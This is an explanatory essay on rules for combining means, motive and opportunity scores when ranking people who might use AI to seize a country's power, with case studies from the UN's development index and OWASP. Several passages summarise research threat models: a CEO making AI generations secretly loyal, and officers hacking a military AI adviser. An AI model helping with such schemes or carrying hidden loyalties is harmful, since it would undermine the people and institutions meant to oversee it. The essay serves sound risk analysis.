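# Combining means, motive and opportunity when ranking actors who might use AI to seize power: product or trade-off

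## Means, motive and opportunity, and the actors being ranked

A criminal investigator asks whether a suspect had the ability to commit the crime (means), a reason to commit it (motive) and a chance to do so (opportunity). Researchers who worry that somebody might use artificial intelligence (AI) to seize power over a country can ask the same three questions about each person in a position to try. They must then combine the answers to judge who poses the greatest danger, and there is more than one way to do that.

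The way means and motive are combined can change which actor ranks as the bigger worry, even when both are equally likely to get an opportunity. Imagined side by side, one actor leads an AI company and has the world's strongest AI systems, the computing power to run them in huge numbers and a great deal of money, but shows little sign of wanting to rule anyone. The other is a head of state (here, any chief political executive, including a prime minister) who has a modest army and a civil service that mostly obeys, and who clearly wants more power. The company leader is the bigger worry if vast means can make up for a weak motive, but the head of state is if a weak motive all but rules a person out.

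### From detective work to forecasting

Criminal law treats means, motive and opportunity differently. A prosecutor generally does not have to prove motive, though a court may hear about it as evidence of intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court of Canada held that motive is never an essential element of an offence. The defendant had mailed a kettle rigged with dynamite and said somebody had fooled him into it. Courts can do without proof of motive because they judge acts that have already happened. Once the bomb had gone off, the remaining questions were who sent it and whether the sender knew it was a bomb.

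A forecaster can't reason back from an event that has already happened, so motive needs more weight. Somebody who would never try to seize power is no threat, however well equipped. The UK's National Protective Security Authority regards capability, opportunity and motivation as the necessary precursors of malign behaviour, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which checks an AI risk case against the authority's guidance on human insiders. Read literally, "necessary" means that an actor who wholly lacks any one of the three can be ruled out.

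### What each factor covers

*Means* are whatever an actor could bring to a seizure of power, including AI systems, computing power, armed force, money and legal authority. The fullest account of how AI adds to them is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study from the research institute Forethought. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. This matters for a coup because even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, whereas an AI workforce that obeys one person would not refuse. A single powerful model may already help a little. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* discusses Claude Mythos, a model that its developer Anthropic considered too dangerous for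 public release, and argues that such a system lets a plotter cause targeted disruption with a smaller coalition.

*Motive* is how much an actor wants the power, net of moral reluctance and fear of failing. Many people would enjoy ruling a country but have little motive in this sense, because they would never do what it takes to get there. Davidson and his co-authors mention personal aggrandisement, ideology and the belief that holding back would lead to something unacceptable, such as a global catastrophe. They also think the most likely usurper is someone who at first wants a much more moderate amount of power.

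Motive is the factor the literature covers least. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how common people who want to seize power are. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes a power-hungry chief executive and leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is. The AI risk case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* dealt with capability and opportunity but had little on motivation. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, profiles people who might misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction by six attributes, none of which is motive: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. That is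 reasonable for Zhang's purpose, which is to help developers test what a model would let a given kind of attacker do. But ranking potential usurpers this way would in effect treat them all as having the same motive, so a general devoted to the constitution would tie with an equally well-armed general who was plotting against it.

*Opportunity* is an opening in which an actor could use the means without anyone stopping them. Crises are the obvious example. Davidson and colleagues point out that the threat of war could lead militaries to deploy AI hastily, with poor safeguards, and that a pandemic or natural disaster might let a head of state deploy AI under emergency powers with little oversight. Oversight can also be weak because outsiders lack expertise. If one company is far enough ahead of its rivals, it may be the only body able to inspect its own systems, so outsiders couldn't tell whether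 the inspection was honest.

### Facts that fit under two headings

Means and opportunity are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If a general commands the only armoured division near the capital, the division counts as means because it is armed force. But an analyst could just as easily count the command as opportunity, because having tanks an hour from parliament gives the general an opening that other officers lack.

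Coup researchers often treat control of institutions as part of opportunity. *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, an explainer from the London School of Economics, describes a long-standing division of the causes of coups into disposition (whether actors want to seize power) and opportunity (whether they can). With only these two categories, control of the army is counted once. It is counted twice if someone uses the opportunity rating from such a scheme alongside a separate rating for means.

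Suppose the analyst counts the general's command of tanks as both means and opportunity. The general then scores high on two of the three factors because of one fact. A head of state whose means are control of the police and whose opportunity is a declared emergency also scores high on two, but because of two separate facts. The ranking shows a tie that the evidence does not support. Worse, the analyst never asked whether there was a presidential guard across the river that would stop the tanks, because the general's command had already been counted as opportunity.

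A table in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) shows how easily the same advantage can be counted twice. It describes each kind of attacker who might secretly tamper with AI models under several headings. For insiders, legitimate access is part of the reason technical capability is rated "high", and direct internal access is listed again under access vectors. The repetition is harmless in a verbal profile, but anyone who turned the columns into numbers and combined them would raise insiders' scores twice for the same access.

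The remedy is to enter each fact only once and ask a different question under each heading. Command of the division is means, and the absence of another force able to stop it is opportunity. What Davidson and colleagues call exclusive access to powerful AI would otherwise fit under both headings, but it can be divided the same way. The system itself is means, and its lead over everyone else's systems is opportunity.

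### Company leaders, heads of state and officers

Davidson and colleagues say the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most advanced systems), heads of state, and military officials.

An AI company leader has no army and would have to get one indirectly. In one route that the three researchers describe, the leader tells the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation does the same to the next until these secretly loyal systems are running military hardware. A head of state already has legal authority over the armed forces and can push for military AI that puts presidential orders first, or can replace civil servants with obedient systems and weaken the courts and the legislature from within. Military officers already command forces, but they can't be certain that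 other units will stand aside. In one of the study's scenarios, a few officers with clearance for the best cyber tools hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds to this list a country's foreign enemies, who might take over an automated military by cyberattack. But the three domestic classes are the hardest to compare, because each is strong where another is weak. Members of two of these classes already meet with each other. Chief executives of several AI companies joined the heads of state at the Group of Seven summit in June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power*.

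Davidson and colleagues name the three classes but give no formula for ranking them, and no published work appears to score them with one. The closest assessment is by Banerjee and Aarne, who rate nation-states as the most likely to tamper with AI models and both insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely. They single out executives for special scrutiny because senior leaders can often override security controls. However, these ratings are not numerical, and they cover tampering with a model rather than taking over a country.

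In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". The figure does not divide the risk between company leaders and the president, so it does not help rank them.

### Attempt, success and harm

"Most dangerous" can mean at least three things, and an actor can be near the top on one and near the bottom on another.

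The first is the chance that an actor will deliberately try to seize power. Banerjee and Aarne separate attempt from success for terrorist organisations, which they consider moderately likely to attempt an attack on AI models but less likely than a state to succeed. In the AXRP interview, Davidson similarly separates uncertainty about whether a company executive would ever decide to do something really egregious from uncertainty about whether the plan would work technically.

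The second is the chance of a successful seizure, which for a ranking should mean the chance that the actor both tries and succeeds. The phrase could also mean the chance that an attempt would succeed if the actor made one, but a company leader with overwhelming AI might score very high on that measure and still be a negligible threat, having no intention of trying. When the ranking counts both trying and succeeding, a colonel who is sure to rebel but has only fifty men also ranks low.

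Expected harm weighs the chance of success by how bad the result would be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats threat, which it breaks into intent and capability, separately from vulnerability and consequence. Consequence depends heavily on the country. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that already autocratic states such as China and Russia run a very large risk of an executive coup, in which a sitting leader removes the last checks on their own power. He says a new dictator in a weaker country matters much less to someone concerned only with who controls the very long-run future, but is awful to someone concerned with the people who live there. The leader of a small autocracy could therefore rank first by chance of success and far lower by harm. Harm also depends on how long it lasts, and *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) warns that rulers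 could use an AI advantage to entrench themselves, which would make the harms very long lasting.

The rankings from here on go by the chance of a successful seizure, meaning that the actor tries to take control of a country's government and succeeds. This is a narrower event than the one Hadshar is most worried about, because no single government makes all the important decisions in the world, and a successful power grab could still be a long way from control of the future. The advantage of ranking by successful seizure is that means, motive and opportunity all directly affect its likelihood. A ranking by attempts would give too much weight to actors with almost no chance of succeeding, and a ranking by harm would need a theory of what each actor would do with the power.

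### Whether strength can make up for weakness

A *compensatory* rule lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. School exams often work this way, so a pupil who does badly in French can raise their average with a good mark in mathematics. Under a *non-compensatory* rule, high scores on other factors cannot make up for a low enough score on one. For example, an applicant who cannot see will not become an airline pilot, however good they are at navigation.

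A compensatory rule lets the computing power of the AI company leader described at the start offset the missing ambition, whereas a non-compensatory rule ranks the leader low however much computing power they have. The non-compensatory rule is intuitive, and the word "necessary" in the British guidance implies it, but it is only as reliable as the motive score. Here that score rests on an outsider's impression of "little apparent wish to rule", which anyone planning to seize power would have good reason to create.

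In practice, people switch between treating these factors as a product and as a trade-off without saying so. Banerjee and Aarne leave cybercriminals off their list of leading threats mainly because tampering with AI models pays badly compared with ransomware or theft. Here a weak motive is enough to exclude an actor, however skilled. With insiders, they weigh the factors against each other. The prospect of prison deters insiders somewhat, but legitimate access and knowledge of the system make an attack more feasible, and insiders stay on the list as moderately likely.

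## Rules for combining three scores into one

Writing the rule as arithmetic keeps an analyst from switching between the two approaches without noticing. Two invented actors, each scored from 0 to 1 on means, motive and opportunity, show how much the choice matters. Actor X scores 0.9 for means, 0.9 for motive and 0.1 for opportunity, so X is well equipped and eager but has almost no opportunity. Actor Y scores 0.5 on all three.

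### Averaging, multiplying, and taking the lowest or highest

The *averaging rule* adds the three scores and divides by three. The *product rule* multiplies them. The *minimum rule* takes an actor's lowest score as the overall score, and the *maximum rule* takes the highest.

| Rule | X | Y | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.633 | 0.5 | X |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.125 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 | Y |
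| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.5 | X |

X and Y are the same in every row, and only the rule changes. The meaningful comparison is between X and Y within a row. X's 0.081 is much lower than 0.633 because multiplying fractions produces a smaller number, and this lowers Y's score too.

Under averaging, X's two high scores outweigh its low score for opportunity. Under the minimum rule, they make no difference, and X would still score 0.1 even with perfect scores for means and motive. An actor with 0.1 on all three factors would therefore tie with X, though hardly anyone would think the two equally dangerous.

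The maximum rule is a poor guide to who might succeed. A general who commands a huge army and is devoted to the constitution would score near 1 because of the army alone. The rule could still be useful for flagging actors who score very high on any one factor, since an analyst may want to give them a second look.

### One formula behind all four

The four rules look unrelated, but a single formula, the *power mean*, produces all of them:

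M = (w1·x1^ρ + w2·x2^ρ + w3·x3^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x1, x2 and x3 are the three scores, w1, w2 and w3 are weights that sum to 1, and ρ (rho) controls how far a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. The analyst raises each score to the power ρ, takes the weighted average of the results, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ to return to the original scale.

When ρ is 1, the powers leave the scores unchanged and the formula is an ordinary average. When ρ is a large positive number, the highest scores dominate. At ρ = 10, for example, 0.9 becomes about 0.35 while 0.1 becomes one ten-billionth, so X's weak opportunity adds almost nothing to the sum. Negative powers give low scores more weight because they turn small numbers into large ones. At ρ = −5, X's 0.1 becomes 100,000 and each 0.9 becomes about 1.7, so the lowest score almost entirely determines the result. The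 result approaches the highest score as ρ increases and the lowest as ρ decreases.

The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because it would require dividing 1 by 0. As ρ approaches 0 from either side, the result approaches the *geometric mean*, which with equal weights is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Taking a cube root never changes which of two numbers is larger, so the geometric mean with equal weights ranks actors in the same order as the product rule.

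The next table shows X's score, with equal weights, as ρ falls. Y scores 0.5 in every row because any power mean of three equal numbers is that number. The last column is explained below.

| ρ | Rule | X's score | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Maximum | 0.9 | not meaningful |
| 2 | | 0.737 | not meaningful |
| 1 | Average | 0.633 | infinite |
| 0.5 | | 0.544 | 2 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.433 | 1 |
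| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.245 | 0.5 |
| −5 | | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| Very negative | Minimum | 0.1 | 0 |

X leads when ρ is above about 0.29, and Y leads below that. The choice between a product and a trade-off is therefore a matter of degree, and an analyst who finds averaging too lenient and multiplying too harsh can pick a value of ρ in between.

Weights can also change the order. Under averaging, X keeps the lead unless opportunity carries more than half the total weight. With the geometric mean, X falls behind Y at equal weights but moves ahead if the weight on opportunity is below about 0.27. Two analysts who both multiply the scores could therefore put different actors first if they choose different weights. Weights have no effect under the minimum and maximum rules, as long as none is zero.

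### How easily one factor replaces another

ρ controls what economists call the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1−ρ) for the power mean. The idea is easiest to understand through an exchange rate, which is how much extra means X would need to keep the same overall score after losing a very small amount of opportunity.

Under averaging, any actor can offset a small loss of opportunity with an equal gain in means. Under the geometric mean, X needs a gain nine times as large as the loss, because its means score is nine times its opportunity score. At ρ = −1, X needs a gain 81 times as large. For Y, whose scores are equal, an equal gain is enough at every value of ρ.

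The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of two scores that goes with a 1% change in this exchange rate between them, with the overall score held constant. The lower the elasticity, the faster the exchange rate rises as an actor's scores become more lopsided. If the elasticity is infinite, the exchange rate never changes, and economists call the factors perfect substitutes. At an elasticity of 1, the exchange rate rises in proportion to the ratio of the scores. At 0.5 it rises twice as fast as the ratio in percentage terms, and at 0 no amount of means can make up for any lost opportunity.

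This interpretation fails when ρ is above 1, where the formula gives a negative number. In that range, an extra point is worth more on a factor where the actor is already strong, so an actor with uneven scores outranks a balanced one with the same average.

### When a zero is fatal

People often defend multiplication because a zero on any factor gives a zero overall. Among the power means, only those with ρ ≤ 0 have this property. If an actor like X had an opportunity score of exactly 0, its overall score would be 0.6 under the average, 0.4 at ρ = 0.5, and about 0.016 at ρ = 0.1.

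Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so with a positive ρ, a score of zero adds nothing to the sum and the other two scores determine the result. With a negative ρ, a score that approaches zero produces a term that grows without limit, which drives the overall result to zero.

An analyst who takes literally the British guidance that capability, opportunity and motivation are all necessary should therefore choose a ρ of 0 or less. In practice, few analysts would give a living politician or executive a motive score of exactly 0, because nobody can be that sure of another person's intentions. The treatment of low scores above 0 therefore matters more than the treatment of exact zeros.

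### The product rule allows trade-offs too

Under the product rule, an actor that scores zero on any factor scores zero overall. When all three scores are above zero, the rule is compensatory, because a higher score on one factor can make up for a lower score on another.

Suppose an actor scores 0.4 for means, 0.6 for motive and 0.5 for opportunity, which gives a product of 0.12. If the motive score halves to 0.3 and the means score doubles to 0.8, the product is still 0.12. But if the motive score halves again, to 0.15, the means score would have to reach 1.6 to keep the product at 0.12, and the scale stops at 1. Even with a means score of 1, the product would be only 0.075.

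When none of the three scores is zero, the top of the scale limits how far high scores can compensate for a low one. If no score can exceed 1, the product can never exceed the lowest score. Even if X raised both means and motive to 1, its opportunity score of 0.1 would keep its product at 0.1, below Y's 0.125. The product rule therefore works much like a non-compensatory rule between X and Y, but like a trade-off between two actors with middling scores. The choice of where to set the top and bottom of the scale can also change rankings in other ways.

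Research on human judgement may have helped blur the distinction. In 1970 the decision researcher Hillel Einhorn proposed two alternatives to the usual assumption that people add up a candidate's qualities. In the *conjunctive* model, a person sets a minimum level for each quality and rejects any candidate who falls below any of them. In the *disjunctive* model, the person judges each candidate by their best quality alone, which is close to the maximum rule.

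To test the conjunctive model on people's actual decisions, Einhorn needed a smooth formula that approximated a set of minimum levels. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) sets out the formula, in which the logarithm of the person's judgement equals a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores. Equivalently, the judgement is the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight. The approximation is reasonable because logarithms change fastest near zero, so differences between low scores count for most. But a person who really applies minimum levels would reject a candidate just below one of them however good the rest of the application was, whereas the formula lets other qualities compensate. *On detecting nonlinear noncompensatory judgment strategies* (Ganzach and Czaczkes, 1995) still described Einhorn's two formulas as the ones researchers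 usually used to detect such strategies.

According to Ogilvie, Einhorn expected people to use the conjunctive model when wrongly accepting a candidate would have serious consequences. That makes sense for hiring, where a bad recruit can do a lot of damage and the employer can usually find somebody else. In ranking potential usurpers, the worse error is to pass over someone who then seizes power. This is a reason to be careful about borrowing strict minimum levels from personnel selection, even if a product or a cut-off turns out to describe the danger correctly.

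### Dropping actors below a cut-off

An analyst can also apply minimum levels directly, by first dropping every actor who scores below a *cut-off* on any factor and then ranking the rest by their average. With a cut-off of 0.2 on each factor, X is dropped for scoring 0.1 on opportunity, and Y stays in with 0.5.

Jedidi and Kohli, who study consumer choice, cite a substantial literature suggesting that shoppers similarly screen the products on sale first, then choose from those that remain. Banerjee and Aarne did roughly the same, without numbers, when they screened out cybercriminals but weighed up insiders.

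The two-step rule is easy to explain and lets the analyst decide which factors need a cut-off. An analyst who believes that only a lack of motive rules an actor out could set a cut-off on motive alone. X, with a motive score of 0.9, would then stay in the ranking and come first.

With a cut-off, a tiny change in one score can greatly change an actor's rank. If X's opportunity score is 0.19, X is left out of the ranking, just like an actor with no opportunity at all. At 0.20, X enters with an average of 0.667 and ranks above Y. Under the product rule, the same change would raise X's score only from 0.154 to 0.162. Nobody can estimate a person's opportunity to seize power to within a hundredth, so two analysts who agree about almost everything could produce very different lists. It helps to repeat the ranking with several cut-offs and name the actors who drop in and out.

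A low score that passes the cut-off also does little to reduce an actor's combined score. An opportunity score of 0.20 is just high enough to keep X in the ranking, and X's strong means and motive then compensate for it as fully as they would under plain averaging.

### How the United Nations changed its formula

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same choice. Its Human Development Index scores countries on health, education and income, each from 0 to 1. From 1990 the index was the average of the three scores, but in 2010 UNDP switched to the geometric mean. The switch would move a country with Y's three scores from below a country with X's to above it.

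UNDP's *Human Development Report 2010* (2010) explained why the Human Development Index switched from an average to a geometric mean. Under an average, the three dimensions were perfect substitutes, so a country could make up for poor health with income at a constant rate. With the geometric mean, poor performance on any dimension shows up directly in the result. UNDP's *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010), written for the UN's Statistical Commission, added that the new method rewards more balanced achievements. Francisco Rodríguez defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), on the website of New York University's Development Research Institute, explaining that the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement under the new formula.

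Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, objected to the monetary value that the Human Development Index implicitly placed on a year of life. Any formula that combines income with life expectancy contains an exchange rate between them, whether or not its designers worked it out. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. It was 51 cents a year for Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, and about $9,000 for the richest countries. The implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times higher.

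Taken at face value, the new index implied that Zimbabwe would improve its human development if it adopted a policy that raised incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened the average life by a year, which UNDP plainly did not intend. The result follows from the feature that Rodríguez was defending. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the level the index counted as zero that a few extra cents were a large proportional gain in its income score, and in a geometric mean a proportional gain in one score can offset a proportional loss in another. UNDP introduced the geometric mean to stop income from making up for poor health, but Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value placed on longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries.

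Rodríguez replied that such trade-offs were not relevant to the index and that it was incorrect even to calculate them. Ravallion (2010) pointed out in the rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because if the trade-offs built into an average are a good reason to abandon it, those built into its replacement matter too.

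Suppose a company leader scores 0.95 for means, 0.6 for opportunity and 0.01 for motive. Raising the motive score to 0.02 would double the product but add only about 0.003 to the average. The product is thus most sensitive to changes in very low scores, and a very low motive score is likely to be little more than a guess, because no outsider could say whether a chief executive's wish to rule a country deserves a 0.01 or a 0.02.

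UNDP still uses the geometric mean to combine its health, education and income scores. Within the education score, however, it takes a plain average of two measures, the years of schooling that adults have had and the years that children can expect. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain that it does this because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get all their children into school. Benin scores 0.213 for adults and 0.578 for children, which average to 0.396. The geometric mean of that figure with Benin's 0.628 for health and 0.550 for income gives an index of 0.515. A plain average of the three would have given 0.525, so the choice of rule makes little difference for a country with fairly even scores.

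An analyst scoring actors could average some scores and multiply others. Money can buy computing power, so it would be reasonable to average the two within an actor's means. The analyst could then multiply means by motive and opportunity, on the view that no amount of money makes up for having no wish to seize power.

The same UNDP notes describe a workaround for zeros. To measure inequality in schooling, the statisticians take a geometric mean across individuals, which would be zero if even one person had no schooling, so they add one year to everyone's record. Analysts who don't want a single 0 to make an actor's whole product zero could similarly replace it with a small number such as 0.01. But the product would be ten times smaller if they chose 0.001 instead, and they would have no basis in the facts about the actor for choosing between the two.

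UNDP also had milder options than the geometric mean. *Inequality Adjustment Criteria for the Human Development Index* (2010) discusses replacing the average with other power means that penalise uneven scores. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) proposed an alternative after finding that UNDP's new index also valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns. A later paper in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, compared UNDP's formula with the kind of index Ravallion preferred. It found that Ravallion's had more sensible trade-offs, but UNDP's produced more sensible rankings. If the only aim is to rank actors, this counts somewhat in favour of the geometric mean, since odd trade-offs at the extremes may do little harm if the order is right.

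The comparison with actors has a limit, however. Whether a year of life is worth 51 cents or $9,000 is a question about values, which UNDP could not have settled by collecting more data. By contrast, an analyst who picks a value of ρ to rank actors is making a causal claim, and could be wrong about whether strong means make up for a weak motive in a seizure of power.

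## How the scoring scale changes the ranking

The product rule can reverse a ranking even when the analyst's opinion of every actor stays the same. Relabelling the scores is enough.

Suppose an analyst rates actors from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) on means, motive and opportunity. Actor P gets 5, 5 and 1, and actor Q gets 3, 3 and 2. A colleague who prefers scales that start at zero subtracts one from every rating, so the scale runs from 0 to 4. P now has 4, 4 and 0, and Q has 2, 2 and 1.

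| Rule and labels | P | Q | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, 1 to 5 | 25 | 18 | P |
| Product, 0 to 4 | 0 | 4 | Q |
| Average, 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 2.67 | P |
| Average, 0 to 4 | 2.67 | 1.67 | P |

Both averages fall by one point, so their order stays the same. With the product, P ranks first under one set of labels and scores zero under the other, although the colleague learned nothing new about either actor.

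### True zeros and comparable units

Whether multiplication makes sense depends on which features of a scale are facts and which are choices. Luce and Suppes illustrate this with age and temperature in *Representational Measurement Theory*. People can measure age in years or months, but its zero is always birth, so a 40-year-old is twice as old as a 20-year-old in any unit. This makes age a *ratio scale*. Everyday temperature is an *interval scale*, because both its unit and its zero are choices. A day at 20°C looks twice as hot as one at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same days are at 68° and 50°.

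The product rule needs ratio scales. If the levels of opportunity are labeled 1 to 5, Q counts as having twice P's opportunity, but if the same levels are labeled 0 to 4, P counts as having none.

Averaging doesn't need a true zero, but it does need comparable units. Suppose the analyst keeps the 1-to-5 ratings for means and motive but reports opportunity as a percentage, with 20% for P and 40% for Q. P's scores of 5, 5 and 20 average 10, while Q's scores of 3, 3 and 40 average 15.3, so Q moves ahead of P. The products are 500 for P and 360 for Q, so P still ranks higher when the scores are multiplied. Multiplying one factor by 20 multiplies every actor's product by 20 and doesn't change the order, but in an average it gives that factor 20 times the weight. An analyst who averages must therefore either assume that one point of opportunity is worth one point of motive or choose weights that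 reflect their relative worth.

A rating from 1 to 5 usually guarantees neither a true zero nor comparable units. The scale is *ordinal*, so a 4 is more than a 3, but by an unknown amount. If the analyst decided that a 2 for opportunity meant four times as much opportunity as a 1, and rewrote it as a 4, Q's product would rise from 18 to 36 and overtake P's 25.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who named these types of scale in the 1940s, argued that researchers should use only statistics that remain valid when they switch between equally legitimate scales, as Hand (1996) explains in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*. This permits very little with purely ordinal ratings. An analyst can safely rank one actor above another if the first is at least as high on every factor and higher on at least one. This doesn't settle the order of P and Q, because each is higher than the other on some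 factor. The minimum rule also gives a stable result if the analyst relabels all three factors in the same way, but it assumes that a 2 for opportunity is lower than a 3 for motive, which separate ordinal scales can't establish.

Not all statisticians accept such restrictions. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to software designers' use of Stevens's categories to guide data analysis, and say this ignores decades of criticism. People in many fields do arithmetic on ratings and get results they can confirm are useful. According to University of Oslo course slides on security risk (2021), if the arithmetic is not well defined, the usefulness of the calculation may need an empirical check. Anyone ranking actors who might use AI to seize power has no list of past cases to check against, so it is safer to follow the restrictions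 here.

### Multiplication as addition on a stretched scale

As in Einhorn's formula, taking logarithms turns a product of positive scores into a sum. In base 2, the logarithms of the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0, 1, 1.58, 2 and 2.32. These add up to 4.64 for P and 4.17 for Q, so P still ranks above Q, as it does when the products are 25 and 18.

If all scores are positive, an analyst who multiplies ratings gets the same ranking as one who adds them after stretching the bottom of the scale and squeezing the top. On the stretched scale, the step from 1 to 2 is about three times as large as the step from 4 to 5. The two analysts therefore disagree only about how far apart the ratings should be.

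The scores must be positive because zero has no logarithm. *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement* (Tversky, 1967) notes that the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of behaviour, in which performance is learning times drive times incentive, orders cases just as an additive theory would, provided all the values are positive. The product of means, motive and opportunity has the same form. The product and the average differ in substance only over whether any actor is at a true zero and how the scores above zero are spaced.

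### What an ordering can reveal without scores

Analysts usually score the factors first and then compute a ranking. In *conjoint measurement*, a theory that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964, the analyst starts with a ranking of whole cases, such as "this general is a bigger threat than that minister", and checks whether any set of scores could reproduce it under a given rule for combining them. Tversky's extension covers products and mixtures of sums and products. It also allows gaps in the ranking, so an expert who can't compare a general with a chief executive can leave that pair out.

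Some rankings can't be produced by adding scores. Suppose experts think a national emergency makes a head of state with loyal troops more dangerous but makes one without them less dangerous, because rivals would use the emergency first. The effect of opportunity then changes direction with the level of means. Birnbaum (1974), in *Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, draws on a 1971 paper by David Krantz and Tversky to explain that no order-preserving change of scale can make an additive rule fit such a crossover. A product of positive scores can't fit it either, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking.

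A true zero also shows up in the ranking. If experts rank actors with greater means above those with lesser means whenever there is some opportunity, but consider them all equally harmless when there is none, their judgments fit a product with a true zero rather than an additive rule.

Another condition bears directly on the company leader and the head of state from the start, who differ in means and motive but have equal opportunity. Suppose experts make these two judgements:

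- An actor with middling means and low motive is at least as dangerous as one with low means and middling motive.
- An actor with high means and middling motive is at least as dangerous as one with middling means and high motive.

Under any additive rule, the two inequalities imply that an actor with high means and low motive is at least as dangerous as one with low means and high motive, because the middling terms cancel when the inequalities are added. The experts would therefore have ranked the company leader level with or above the head of state without giving anybody a number. If they reject that ranking, they are neither adding scores nor multiplying positive ones.

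An analyst can tell some rules apart only by comparing actors who differ in all three factors. Kenneth Spence, another psychologist, proposed a rival to Hull's theory that multiplies learning by the sum of drive and incentive. Tversky points out that the two theories predict the same order whenever any one factor stays fixed. Likewise, an analyst who compared only generals with equally large armies could not distinguish a full product from a rule that multiplies means by the sum of motive and opportunity.

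Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) acknowledge in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that researchers have doubted how practical this method is. One careless comparison can break a condition that the expert's other answers satisfy. A bigger problem for ranking usurpers is that the starting order would have to come from experts' opinions. The method would therefore uncover the rule the experts use, which may not be the one that governs seizures of power.

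### How OWASP scores an attacker with no motive

Security methods used in practice tend to settle on one rule for combining scores. The Risk Rating Methodology from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, helps companies decide which software flaws to fix first. It estimates the likelihood of an attack by taking the plain average of eight ratings, each between 0 and 9. Four describe the group of attackers (skill, motive, opportunity and size), and four describe the flaw, such as how easy it is to discover. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

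The lowest option for motive is 1, for "low or no reward", so an attacker with no motive who gets 9 on everything else averages 8, well inside the high band. Changing the 1 to a 0 would only reduce the average to 7.875. Motive is one of eight ratings, so moving it from the lowest option to the highest adds only one point to the average, and each band is about three points wide. Averaging only skill, motive and opportunity would still give this attacker 6.33, which is also in the high band.

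Letting skill offset a low motive score makes some sense for a website, because OWASP's ratings describe groups. If the group is everybody on the internet, somebody in it will probably want to attack. But in a ranking of individual actors, a particular general's skill can't make up for having no wish to seize power.

Multiplying OWASP's ratings would not fix the problem. Opportunity is the only likelihood factor that can be rated 0, and it gets that rating when an attack requires full access or expensive resources. A stranger is unlikely to carry out such an attack, but a chief executive may already have full access and plenty of money. Multiplying would therefore give a score of zero to attacks that only someone like a chief executive could carry out.

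People can misread even the direction of a scale. OWASP gives more skilled attackers a higher number. On OWASP's discussion page *Talk:How to value the real risk*, a contributor objected that a flaw anyone could exploit with one click should score highest, since both unskilled people and experts could use it. The objection confuses the skill an attacker has with the skill an attack needs, which is an easy mistake to make with this scale. OWASP now opens the text with a disclaimer about years of debate over skill levels, refers readers to more mature methods, and says it will not accept edits on the subject.

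OWASP encourages users to change the scores and weights until the results match those of a team of experts, but this match can't show that the experts are right.

### Two American government methods

The US Department of Homeland Security has multiplied intent by capability to rate terrorist threats to sectors such as banking and dams. *Threat-Based Approach to Risk* (French, Kim and Vasilev, 2008) describes the department's method, the Strategic Homeland Infrastructure Risk Assessment. Analysts place a group's capability and intent at defined levels. The department then converts each level to a value between 0 and 1, with gaps that reflect how far apart the analysts think the levels are. This is more careful than multiplying raw ratings, because someone has at least had to decide how to space the values.

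The bottom of the scale is still a problem because the lowest levels depend on what the intelligence agencies know. The lowest level of current capability is "no evidence of existing capability", and the lowest tier for interest in a sector applies when there is no known information about a threat to it. Someone plotting in secret could be placed in both. Converting either level to 0 would treat missing evidence as proof of safety. For risk models that don't allow multiplication, French and colleagues offer a grid that assigns each pair of levels a threat level from low to high.

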